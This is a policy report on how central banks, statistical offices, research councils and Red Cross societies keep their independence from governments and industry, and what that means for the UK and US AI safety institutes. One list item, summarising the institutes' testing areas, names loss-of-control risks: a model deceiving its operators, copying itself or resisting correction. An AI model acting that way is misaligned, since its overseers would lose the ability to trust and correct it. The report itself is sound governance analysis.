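# How public bodies tied to the state stay independent, and what their record means for AI safety institutes

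## What it means to be tied to the state and independent of it

Governments create, fund or recognise many bodies that they expect to act on their own judgement. Central banks, national statistical offices, research councils and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies are old examples. Since 2023 several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. The arrangement is strained when a government wants a say in what such a body publishes.

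In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Three weeks later Ted Budd, a senator from the president's party, wrote to two White House officials and asked them to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

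The older bodies have faced such conflicts with governments, and sometimes with industry, for decades. Their record is the best available guide to which design features decide how these conflicts end, and so to what might work for the new bodies.

### Independent of whom?

A public body's sponsor is the government, ministry or minister that creates, funds or recognises it. A body is independent from its sponsor if it can reach and publish findings its government dislikes without being punished or overruled. For example, a statistical office has this independence if it can announce a jump in inflation a month before an election without its director losing their job.

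Independence from industry is separate from independence from the state. A body is independent of industry if it can reach and publish findings that the firms it examines dislike without losing staff, money or access. For example, an AI safety institute would be independent in this sense if it could report that a company's model helps people break into computers and still receive that company's next model for testing. The opposite is usually called capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

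A public body can be independent of politicians but not of industry, or the reverse, and it may sometimes gain one kind of independence by giving up some of the other. If a regulator lives on fees from the firms it licenses, its ministry cannot threaten it with budget cuts, but it depends on those firms for its income. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, therefore rate separately how independent an agency is in practice from politicians and from the regulated firms. Maggetti has also suggested that an agency that depends on its industry may find it easier to resist politicians. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, included this idea among the hypotheses in their study of European regulators.

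### On paper and in practice

A body's formal independence is the freedom from its sponsor that the law and its founding documents give it. For example, a statute may give the governor of a central bank a fixed eight-year term. Actual independence is how free the body is in practice. A central bank shows it when its governor raises interest rates just before an election, angers the government, and still serves the full term.

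An agency can be more or less independent in practice than it is in law. Among the sixteen European regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti compare, Sweden's financial regulator has strong legal protections but does not seem to have much freedom in practice, while Germany's, BaFin, looks freer in practice than on paper. Local custom explains some of this. Hanretty and Koop point out that drafters of statutes in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers meant for unexpected situations, not regular use. A foreigner who read only the statute would think the agency far less independent than it is. In other countries, politicians habitually ignore legal provisions that get in their way, and the same reader would think the agency more independent than it is.

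Actual independence is also harder to see. The natural test is what happens when a body and its sponsor disagree. An observer can learn very little from a long quiet period, because a free body that happens to agree with its government leaves the same record as an obedient one. Open conflicts also reveal only part of the problem. Hanretty and Koop count an agency as politically independent to the degree that politicians do not interfere in its daily decisions through inducements or threats, and to the degree that its staff do not take politicians' preferences into account. Staff who soften a finding in advance, because they can guess how the minister will react, fail the second half of that definition even if no one has interfered.

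Most of this vocabulary comes from the study of regulators, which write rules and impose sanctions. Some of the bodies in this report do neither. They need protection for their findings and their freedom to publish them.

### Seven features

Seven features of a body's design recur in the evidence: its legal basis, the rules for appointing and removing its head, its funding, its staff, its access to information, control over its publications, and an outside guardian. Each can protect a body, but can also work against it.

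The legal basis comes first because the others often depend on it. A minister who wants to abolish a body created by statute, or change its purpose, has to win a vote in the legislature, but if a minister created the body by announcement, another announcement is enough. A statute doesn't guarantee independence, though, because it can also give the minister power to direct the body.

The detailed rules on appointment and removal matter more than the general principle. Gilardi's index of formal independence, as described by Gilardi and Maggetti, covers the length of the head's term, who appoints the head, whether anyone can dismiss the head, whether the term is renewable and whether the head may hold other public offices. A head with a long term and protection from dismissal can deliver bad news more easily than one with a short renewable term, who has a reason to please whoever decides on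 the renewal.

Funding protects a body's independence when it is settled for several years at a time or comes from a source the sponsor does not control, and threatens it when the sponsor sets the amount each year. Many arrangements fall between the two. When British ministers founded their AI safety institute, they promised to keep its annual funding level for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

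Staff are a strength if the body can hire experts on its own terms and pay them properly. The risk is that the experts come from the firms under examination and expect to go back. Gilardi and Maggetti count this "revolving door" as a sign of dependence, whether it connects the body to industry or to politics. By that measure, Britain's AI Security Institute has ties to both. It lists a director who used to advise the prime minister on AI, a research director from Google DeepMind, and a vice-chair who has been the prime minister's AI adviser and has led a team at OpenAI. These backgrounds don't prove anything about their conduct, and it is hard to see where else a government would find people who understand the technology.

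A public body's access to a firm's information can rest on a legal right or on the firm's consent. A legal right to demand documents lets the body examine even a hostile firm. If access depends on consent, the firm can withdraw it in response to an unwelcome report.

Whoever controls publication decides whether outsiders learn what the body found. The strongest protection is a rule that fixes the date and form of release in advance, so that any delay attracts attention. If a ministry must approve each report, it can block publication, and vague wording can have much the same effect. The British institute's founding paper, for example, provides for it to share results "as appropriate" but does not specify who judges what is appropriate.

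The last feature is an outside guardian, a body beyond the sponsor's reach, such as a court or an international federation, that can censure, suspend or defend the independent body. A guardian gives the sponsor a reason not to interfere. But if its main sanction is suspension, it may hurt the body it meant to protect, because the victim of the interference loses its standing.

Gilardi's index covers the first four of these features fairly well. It omits control of publication, which makes sense for agencies whose decisions are public anyway but would be a serious gap when measuring a body that only tests and reports.

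### Four older families

Central banks issue a country's money and set its short-term interest rates, and many also supervise commercial banks. They are tied to the state by statute and, usually, by the government's role in choosing the governor. Governments want them to be independent because a politician close to an election has reason to prefer cheap credit now and inflation later, and lenders know it. Scholars first measured formal independence in central banks. Gilardi and Maggetti trace the concept to this literature, which distinguishes political independence (the bank chooses its own objectives) from economic independence (it uses its instruments without restriction). Gilardi (2007) later compared regulators with central banks to see how far the same credibility problem explains the independence of both.

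Statistical offices measure population, prices, jobs and output. The state pays for them, often houses them inside a ministry, and usually gives them a legal right to demand answers from households and firms. Voters judge governments by the figures, so ministers have an interest in the results. Ministers also have a reason not to interfere. Pensions, wage agreements and government bonds may depend on the inflation rate, and a rate that investors believe is doctored is of little use to the government.

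Research councils, such as the National Science Foundation in the United States, distribute public money to scientists. The government sets the budget and often broad priorities, while the council picks the projects, normally on the advice of other scientists in the field. Ministers rarely know enough to choose between two proposals in protein chemistry. They may also be glad not to have made the choice when a grant turns out to be unpopular.

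Red Cross and Red Crescent societies run ambulances, blood services, first-aid training and disaster relief in more than 190 countries, and in wartime they can assist the medical services of the armed forces. Each has a legal position known as the auxiliary role, which means it assists the public authorities in humanitarian work but must keep its autonomy. The government recognises the society in law and often pays for part of its work. It has reason to want the society independent because relief workers need every side of a conflict to let them through, and rebels are unlikely to admit people they see as working for the government. The movement's international bodies in Geneva also help protect the societies' independence.

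These four families offer more evidence about sponsors than about industry. Only central banks, in their role as bank supervisors, spend much time examining powerful companies. Most evidence on how firms gain influence over their examiners comes from regulators and inspectorates.

### AI safety institutes

The first AI safety institute came out of the summit on AI safety that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That month, ministers turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, which they had announced in April with an initial £100 million, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. They described it as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. The US Commerce Department created its own institute the same month, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Japan,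 Singapore and other governments also set up institutes, and an international network now publishes shared advice on how to measure what AI models can do.

Both original institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one became CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most writing about it uses the earlier name.

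The work falls into testing, research and advice. In testing, staff probe a model to find out what it can do and how it fails. The British founding paper names four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- harm to society, for instance through manipulation or bias
- the strength of a model's safeguards against people determined to get round them
- loss of control, meaning a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction

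Institutes test some models before the developers release them. This pre-release access is the most valuable thing an institute gets from the companies. The AISI also researches better tests and ways of making models safer, and has more than £15 million for grants to outside scientists. It advises ministers, allied governments and developers.

The American remit is different. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, describes it on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. Its tasks include evaluating American and foreign systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and representing the country abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The same small office therefore examines the companies and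 defends their interests overseas, an awkward combination for anyone concerned about its independence from industry.

Neither institute is at arm's length from its government in the usual sense. An arm's-length body is a public body outside a ministry's direct line of command, though the ministry funds it and sets its broad purpose. The AISI says that it works "in the heart of the UK government". In July 2026 responsibility for it moved closer to the centre of government, from the science department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. CAISSI belongs to an agency inside the Commerce Department.

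Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not certify any system as safe, and that it is not responsible for decisions to release one. Companies had pledged to give the taskforce early access, but ministers wrote only that they would *seek* the same for its successor. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that nobody in the federal government or at the leading firms has a legal duty to listen to the American centre. Most of the other institutes are in a similar position. The table compares the institutes with the older families in general terms, since the details vary from country to country.

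| Body | Advice or decisions | Legal powers | Firms it oversees | Secrecy of its material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Advice, in the form of test results and research | Usually none over developers, who grant access by agreement | A handful | High: unreleased models, trade secrets, knowledge about weapons |
| Central bank | Decisions, chiefly on interest rates | Strong, under statute | None in monetary policy; dozens to thousands of banks where it supervises them | Mixed: the bank announces rates, but keeps files on individual banks closed |
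| Statistical office | Neither; it publishes figures | Usually a right to demand answers | None, though it surveys thousands | Individual answers secret, totals public |
| Research council | Decisions on grants | Conditions attached to its grants | None | Low, apart from applications and reviews |
| Red Cross or Red Crescent society | Mainly services, some advice | No power to compel; legal protection for its emblem | None | Personal details of the people it helps |

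The "handful" is five companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the American centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies it was already working with. A supervisor of two thousand banks can tolerate one of them being furious with it. If one of these five developers stopped cooperating, the centre would lose access to a large part of the field it exists to monitor, and everyone involved knows this from the start.

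Secrecy matters more for an institute's independence from its sponsor. British ministers argued in 2023 that only a government could run the tests that bear on national security, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason to put an institute inside the state, but it also means that a government that wants to withhold a report about a dangerous model will often have a plausible security reason, and outsiders will have no easy way to tell whether it is the real one.

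## Why governments bind themselves and how firms gain influence

When a government can quietly withhold awkward reports, outsiders have less reason to believe the ones it releases. Similarly, governments that set interest rates themselves had trouble persuading people that prices would stay stable, and many eventually handed the job to an independent central bank.

### A promise nobody believes

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) builds on an example from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) to explain why inflation ends up too high even when the policymaker is far-sighted and wants exactly what the public wants.

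Workers and firms agree wages based on the inflation they expect, and the policymaker then chooses actual inflation. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper, so firms hire more workers and output goes up. A policymaker who wants more output therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then deliver higher inflation.

Barro and Gordon wrote this in terms of unemployment. The version below uses output, as Midthjell (2016), in *Monetary Policy*, a lecture at the University of Oslo, also does. The policymaker tries to make this loss as small as possible:

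Loss = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)², where y = b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the rate people expected, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The policymaker wants an output gap of k and puts weight λ on output relative to inflation. One point of surprise inflation produces extra output of b.

Barro and Gordon argue that governments want output above normal because income tax and unemployment benefits leave people working less than would be best for the country. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) points out that a government could attack such problems directly. If it solved them all, k would be zero and the temptation would disappear.

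The solution takes three steps.

1. By the time the policymaker acts, wages are already in place, so it treats πᵉ as a given number. The loss is smallest where π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0.
2. People understand this calculation, so on average they expect the inflation they get, and π = πᵉ.
3. The surprise is then zero, and the equation shrinks to π = λbk.

That last expression is the inflation bias. With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 2, it comes to one percentage point. Output is no higher than it would have been at zero inflation, so the inflation harms the country without any benefit.

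| Situation | Inflation | Output gap | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero, and the policymaker breaks it | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| People believe a promise of zero, and the policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| People expect the policymaker to do what suits it | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

The promise is hard to believe because, as the first row shows, the policymaker can gain by breaking it, though only once. If people expect inflation of 1, keeping it at zero doesn't help either, because output falls a point below normal and the loss rises to 2.25.

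### A banker who minds inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a country can gain by appointing a central banker who does not share its own priorities. If the new banker dislikes inflation so much that λ falls to 0.1, the bias becomes 0.1 × 1 × 2, or 0.2 points. Society's loss, still measured with its own λ of 0.5, falls from 1.50 to 1.02. This works only if ministers cannot overrule the banker. If they can, people will again base their inflation expectations on what ministers would do.

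A conservative banker does less to protect output when a shock hits. For example, if a jump in oil prices would otherwise cut output by 3 per cent, a banker who shares the public's priorities would let inflation rise by one percentage point, which would limit the fall in output to 2 per cent. The conservative banker would allow only 0.27 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.7 per cent. With these figures, the conservative banker is still the better choice unless the standard deviation of shocks exceeds about 3.3 per cent of output. This is why Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

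Economists have since looked for solutions with smaller drawbacks. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson proposes keeping a banker with ordinary priorities and setting the inflation target below the rate society wants. In his example, a target of minus 1 per cent produces zero inflation on average, and the banker cushions shocks as before. The result holds if a slump this year does not drag on into the next. Midthjell also describes Susanne Lohmann's proposal (1992) to let the government override the bank after very large shocks. A banker who knows this gives way in advance, so the government never uses the override.

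Reputation can partly restrain governments without any law. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) models a policymaker who promises zero inflation. If the policymaker breaks the promise, people expect high inflation for one period. This penalty is as large as the gain from cheating, but the policymaker gives it less weight because it comes later. Fear of losing trust therefore cannot keep inflation at zero, but it can keep it between zero and the rate the policymaker would choose if reputation did not matter.

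### What a government promises when it founds an institute

Most of this logic fits an AI safety institute badly, because the institute doesn't set anything like an inflation rate and nobody signs a wage contract based on its forecasts. The commitment that matters is the government's promise to let the institute publish findings that embarrass ministers or a favoured company.

As with inflation, the promise is easy to make at the launch, when there are no findings yet, and tempting to break when a bad one arrives. But a government that breaks it faces much weaker penalties. When a central bank breaks its word on inflation, everyone can see it, and lenders and unions respond within months. By contrast, the public may never learn that a report was withheld. It learned of the June 2026 pause in CAISI's reports only because unnamed people talked to a newspaper. Even when the news gets out, borrowing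 costs don't rise.

Rogoff's remedy of appointing a conservative central banker doesn't carry over either, because a central banker sets interest rates, while an institute's director decides nothing outside the institute. A strict director could only add to the findings that ministers don't want to read. Fixed publication dates would help more, since they make a broken promise easy to spot.

### How sponsors keep control

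Commitment theory explains why a government might tie its own hands. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll began from a different question: how politicians who hand over a task avoid losing control of it. Their joint survey, which appeared under a shared pen name (McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law*), treats the politician as a principal and the public body as an agent. The principal risks getting something it does not want under three conditions:

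- the agent can act without asking first
- the two want different things
- the principal cannot reverse the result without cost

A body that publishes test results can meet all three. The last is especially awkward for a sponsor because published findings can't be made secret again, so a sponsor who worries about them has good reason to want a say before release.

American politicians have many ways to punish a public body after it acts. They can cut its budget, forbid it to spend money on a particular purpose, tie up its managers in hearings, or abolish it. Weingast called these powers "the big club behind the door". Officials avoid doing things that would provoke such punishment, so politicians seldom need to use it.

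Politicians can also avoid the work of monitoring an agency by waiting for complaints, which McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared to fire alarms. Suppose the law puts a policy at 0 on some scale and the agency would prefer 10. An affected group loses 1 for each step away from 0, and loses 4 by complaining. If the agency judges the group's tolerance correctly, it can move the policy to 4 without ever drawing a complaint. For an AI safety institute, the groups best placed to complain are the developers. They notice at once when a report hurts them, and a large company can complain to a minister with little effort.

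Procedures can serve the same end. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, give the example of Congress requiring the Environmental Protection Agency in 1977 to keep a fuller written record and state its intentions more clearly. These requirements appear to be about fairness, but they also warn politicians of a decision while they still have time to stop it. The evidence that procedures work this way is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* studied a reform of payments to doctors under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. It found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. The consultation therefore did not steer the agency as Congress wanted, though Congress may still have influenced it in other ways.

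This account predicts that a body will obey its sponsor in its first years. The sponsor has just chosen its purpose, location and head, and a small staff has no reason to provoke the people who decide next year's budget. The body becomes more independent when it answers to several authorities who disagree, because overturning its decisions may then take more votes than anyone can gather. American agencies sometimes benefit from this, but CAISI benefits less because a president can dismiss most senior officials without asking Congress. Britain has far fewer ways to block a government with a majority, so political disagreement gives its institute less protection.

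### Autonomy as something a body earns

Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, gives a more hopeful account, based on American departments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He calls a body autonomous when it acts on its own wishes and politicians defer to it despite preferring something else.

His opening case is Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Department of Agriculture. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, denounced Pinchot's bureau as a fraud. Two years later Congress gave it the national forest reserves over Cannon's objections. Pinchot had publicised the bureau's expertise and won support from groups with little else in common, including women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. He then imposed fees on logging, mining and grazing that the 1905 act did not mention.

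The Interior Department, which lost the forests, is the more instructive case. It managed huge areas of public land, paid out Civil War pensions and had more than $100 million to spend on irrigation, yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the feeblest agency in the government of its day. In his account, it lacked a varied set of supporters and a reputation for doing something nobody else could do. In a later article with George Krause, Carpenter defines reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation that many different audiences hold. The number of audiences matters for an AI safety institute because, if only five developers understand its work well enough to admire it, its reputation depends on them.

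A sceptic could answer that Pinchot persuaded Congress in 1905 rather than defying it, since some members who had applauded Cannon's attack voted for the transfer. If he changed what they wanted, they were not deferring to him. The fees are stronger evidence for Carpenter, because they angered politicians who then failed to stop them. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in these histories, since a bureau needs some freedom before it can do the work that builds its reputation.

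Carpenter's account also implies that new bodies start out weak, but for a different reason. They have no record and few supporters, whatever their statutes provide. Successful officials began with small experiments, publicised the results and built support over a long period. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind the food and drug law of 1906, campaigned for twenty years. A sponsor who stops a young institute from publishing therefore also takes away its means of becoming hard to overrule.

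### What firms know

Firms, as well as ministers, can threaten an agency's independence. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that the groups with enough at stake to organise get their way. Suppose a rule moves $100 million from ten million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $10 and each firm gains $20 million, so only the firms will hire a lobbyist. McNollgast places Stigler among the scholars who concluded that public agencies generally serve special interests.

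Stigler's account does not explain why politicians who could see an agency favouring an industry would let it continue, when some of them would gain votes by stopping it. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), attribute this to information that politicians lack. In their model, a legislature employs an agency to find out whether a firm's costs are high or low. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are low. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide it. The firm profits if the agency hides this proof, so it has a reason to reward the agency for doing so.

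The solution is to reward officials for reporting the proof by at least as much as the firm could offer them to hide it. If hiding the proof is worth 30 to the firm, and the firm must spend 2 to give an official 1 unit of benefit (perhaps through an inefficient method such as promising a future job), it can offer at most 15. A reward of 15 for reporting the proof is therefore enough to remove the temptation. The legislature can also write rules under which the firm gains less from its secret. It follows that firms have most influence where outsiders know least, which is discouraging for AI safety, a field that depends on unreleased models and classified tests.

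### When the firm can say no

The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model has some chance of finding the proof, but an institute that relies on firms' consent may never get to look for it. An example with invented figures shows how much this matters.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gains 10 from a good report on its new AI model and loses 30 from a bad one. From its own tests, it estimates the chance of a bad report at p. If it submits the model, it can expect 10(1 − p) − 30p, which is 10 − 40p. If it refuses, it gets 0, so it submits only when p is under 25 per cent. If refusing carries a penalty of 20, such as the loss of a government contract, the developer submits whenever 10 − 40p is greater than −20, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. A penalty of 30 would raise it to 100 per cent.

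Suppose that p is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across many AI models, so that half of them would earn a bad report. Without the penalty, the institute sees a quarter of the models and finds that one in eight of those is bad, so it catches only one in sixteen of all the bad models. With the penalty, it catches nine in sixteen. The published results also look much better under the voluntary system, because firms don't submit the models most likely to earn a bad report.

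Private reporting can also raise the threshold. If the institute passes bad results to the developer in private, the developer might lose only 5 from a bad report instead of 30, and the threshold rises to 67 per cent without any penalty. The institute then sees many more models and the developer can fix some of the faults, but the public learns less. An institute that wants access has its own reasons to be discreet, so this can happen without anyone offering a bribe or a job.

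The arithmetic leaves out some reasons to cooperate. A developer may value free expert testing, or want goodwill in case ministers later write a law. Customers may also assume an untested product is bad, which would penalize the developer without any law. These would all raise the threshold, though the delay might lower it again for a developer racing to release.

### Predictions

The theories lead to different expectations, which the older bodies and the new institutes can test.

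- On commitment theory, governments should protect a body most firmly where a broken promise soon costs them money. Central banks and price statistics should do well, and AI safety institutes should get weak legal protection.
- If the principal-agent account is right, open clashes should be rare and pressure should come through budgets, appointments and approval before release. Interference should follow changes of government, and bodies whose masters disagree should be freer.
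- If Carpenter is right, age and varied supporters should matter more than the statute when a sponsor and a body collide. An old body with a thin legal basis should often survive a fight that a young one with a good statute loses.
- On the capture account, examiners should go easier on firms that supply their information or their next job, and the effect should be largest where nobody else can check the findings.
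- If the access arithmetic is roughly right, developers should cooperate most readily when they expect to do well or when the results stay private. Refusals should cluster around the AI models that most need testing, unless refusing costs something.

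## Statistics and shocks: central banks and regulators

These predictions are easiest to check for central banks, because almost every country has one, its charter is public, and inflation is a common measure of how well it does its job. There is no equivalent measure for the work of a research council or an AI safety institute.

### Scoring a central bank

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built the index that many later researchers have used or adapted. They read the charters of up to 72 central banks, 21 in industrial countries and 51 in developing ones, and coded sixteen provisions for each of four periods between 1950 and 1989. Each provision is scored from 0 (least independence) to 1 (most). They left out how governments applied the law, which they wanted to measure separately.

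The provisions fall into four groups, covering the governor, the power to make policy and win disputes, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the government. The lending rules carry half the total weight. A government that can borrow freely from its central bank can in effect print money to pay its bills. Within each group, some items count for more than others. The table gives the codes for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

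| Group | Weight | Codes for the Federal Reserve, 1980s | Group score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | Four-year term 0.25; choice of the chair 0.50; dismissal 0.00; no other government post 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Policy and disputes | 0.15 | Government has the last word, though the bank may protest 0.20; no role in the budget 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices, next to goals that may conflict with them 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
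| Lending limits | 0.50 | No direct loans 1.00; loose limits on lending against securities 0.33; terms agreed with the government 0.33; only the central government may borrow 1.00; minor rules 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.48 |

The Federal Reserve's score of zero for protection from dismissal is odd, because the law lets a president remove its governors only "for cause". The coders may have been thinking of the chair, whose separate four-year post has no such clause. If they had given 0.83, the score for a head who can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, the total would have been 0.52. Protection from dismissal adds at most 0.05 to the total on this index, although it has been the subject of the biggest recent fight over the Federal Reserve.

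A charter may not show how independent a central bank is in practice, so Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each bank changed its governor. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and the average governor served about thirteen months. Turkey's charter scored 0.46 in the 1980s, almost the same as the American one, but Turkey changed governors every two and a half years that decade, while the United States did so once. Inflation averaged 41 per cent in Turkey and 5 per cent in the United States.

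Low turnover of governors does not necessarily mean that a central bank is independent, because a governor who always obeys the government can easily keep the job. Iceland had the lowest turnover in the sample and the highest inflation of any industrial country. Cukierman and colleagues therefore treat turnover as informative mainly when it exceeds about one change every four years, since governors who serve less than four years usually leave before the government does.

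### What the scores predict

The best-known result comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), who compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988 using an index of central bank independence that ran from 1 to 4, with 4 the most independent. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of about 3 per cent. New Zealand scored 1 and had 7.6 per cent, and Spain scored 1.5 and had 8.5 per cent. Countries with independent banks did not seem to have slower growth or higher unemployment. Their output did not vary more either, although Rogoff's model of the conservative banker suggests that it should.

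Cukierman and colleagues found the same link between law and inflation in industrial countries. They estimated that a country with 5 per cent inflation and a charter as weak as Norway's (0.17) would have about 3 per cent inflation if its charter were as strong as the Federal Reserve's.

In developing countries, inflation had no detectable relation to the central bank's charter but a strong relation to how often its governor was replaced. The estimate implies that a country with 20 per cent inflation would have about 29 per cent if it replaced its governor every two and a half years instead of every five. Laws in poorer and richer countries scored about the same, with a median of 0.33 in one group and 0.34 in the other. The groups differed in whether governments followed those laws, and a governor's legal term explained very little of how long governors actually stayed in office.

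In the industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government produced the whole result. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who makes policy and on objectives added nothing measurable. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* makes a similar point, and notes that it has little bearing on the Federal Reserve, which cannot finance the government directly. For a body copying the design, a specific ban on loans is much easier to check than a general guarantee of freedom, because anyone who reads the bank's accounts can see when a government breaks the ban.

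Cukierman and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that governors left before their legal terms ended. It did not once they accounted for turnover itself. Short tenures seem to be harmful whether or not the law promised longer ones.

Later studies cover more countries and years. Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan (2001) compiled new turnover figures for developing countries and found that the link with inflation depended heavily on a few countries with very high inflation. Legal independence, however, now looks more useful in poorer countries than it did in 1992. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti (2001), in *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies*, scored the new central banks of 26 former socialist countries. Strong charters made no difference to inflation in the first years after communism, but went with lower inflation once a country had freed its prices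 and trade and kept them free. Garriga (2016) extended the 1992 index to 182 countries. She and Cesar Rodriguez then studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the bank more independence, especially in democracies.

The most detailed index is Romelli's, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*. It scores central banks in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 on 42 provisions, including control of their own finances and the duty to report. It confirms that central banks generally became more independent in law over five decades.

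Carola Binder (2021) measured political pressure directly, by recording every mention of a government pressuring its central bank in country reports from two business-intelligence firms. Her data cover 118 banks from 2010. About a tenth of the banks came under pressure in an average year, nearly always to make credit cheaper, and inflation tended to be higher afterwards. Some of the pressured banks had strong charters. Her method catches conflicts that end without a dismissal, which governor turnover doesn't show, but it misses private pressure and governors who give way in advance.

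### What else could explain the pattern

Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that low inflation and central bank independence both result from political pressure by the financial sector. Banks and other lenders lose money when inflation erodes the value of what borrowers owe them, so where the financial sector is united and politically strong, it presses for low inflation and for an independent central bank to deliver it. Posen built a measure of this opposition to inflation. When he added it to the comparison of rich countries, central banks' legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation.

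If Posen is right, a government can't get low inflation by passing a statute, because the statute survives only as long as powerful people, such as bankers, want it. Carpenter found something similar in the history of American bureaus, where allies outside the government mattered more than legal powers. This is bad news for a new testing institute, which would need similar support from a group that loses money when unwelcome findings stay secret, and no such group has organised yet.

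Posen's case is weaker because his measure is indirect. It rests on features such as how a country regulates its banks and how many political parties it has, which could affect inflation in other ways. The British reform of 1997 also counts against him, because it changed the law overnight while the City of London stayed the same.

Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) compared about sixty countries, controlling for earlier inflation, political instability, government debt, openness to trade and other factors. They found that legal independence had no visible effect on inflation, while openness and debt did. Their controls are sensible, but an independent central bank may have helped to keep earlier inflation low, so controlling for earlier inflation can hide part of the effect of independence.

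Causation may also run in the other direction, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the main criticisms of the early studies. A public that hates inflation might demand both stable prices and an independent bank. The usual example is Germany, where the public remembered the hyperinflation of 1923.

The problem is worse with turnover, because governments sack governors when prices rise too fast. Cukierman and colleagues checked for this by comparing one decade with the next. High turnover in one decade predicted high inflation in the next, and high inflation also predicted high turnover. They describe a vicious circle in which inflation damages the bank's authority and the weakened bank then allows more inflation. This supports a real effect of independence, though a smaller one than the raw comparison suggests. Comparing whole decades also makes it hard to tell which came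 first.

Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled the results of 59 studies of whether central bank independence lowers inflation. They found that journals had favoured striking results. After correcting for this, they still found that independence lowers inflation, but in rich countries the result depended on which index and which years a researcher picked. A fair reading is that legal independence probably helps, but by less than the famous scatter plots of the early 1990s suggested, and mostly where governments obey the law.

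### Regulators and the letter of the law

Regulators have no single outcome like inflation, so researchers have compared the law with signs of what happens in practice.

Gilardi scored the statutes of regulators in seventeen European countries and seven sectors for independence, from 0 to 1, much as Cukierman had done for central banks. Regulators of newly opened markets such as telecoms and electricity generally had stronger legal protection than those for food safety or the environment. That fits commitment theory, because a company about to build a power station wants assurance that ministers won't cut its prices afterwards.

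Martino Maggetti (2007) then asked whether the statutes made a difference. He compared sixteen regulators, using questionnaires about matters such as budgets, contacts and careers to rate their independence in practice. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Being older helped, as did working in a political system where many parties could block a change and belonging to European networks of regulators. Such a network gives an agency colleagues abroad who notice when its government interferes. But with only sixteen cases, one or two different ratings could change the result, and agency staff may overrate their own independence.

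Hanretty and Koop reached a more encouraging answer using a larger sample and a more objective measure, how often agency heads changed. They found that agencies with stronger statutes were more independent, even after allowing for other influences.

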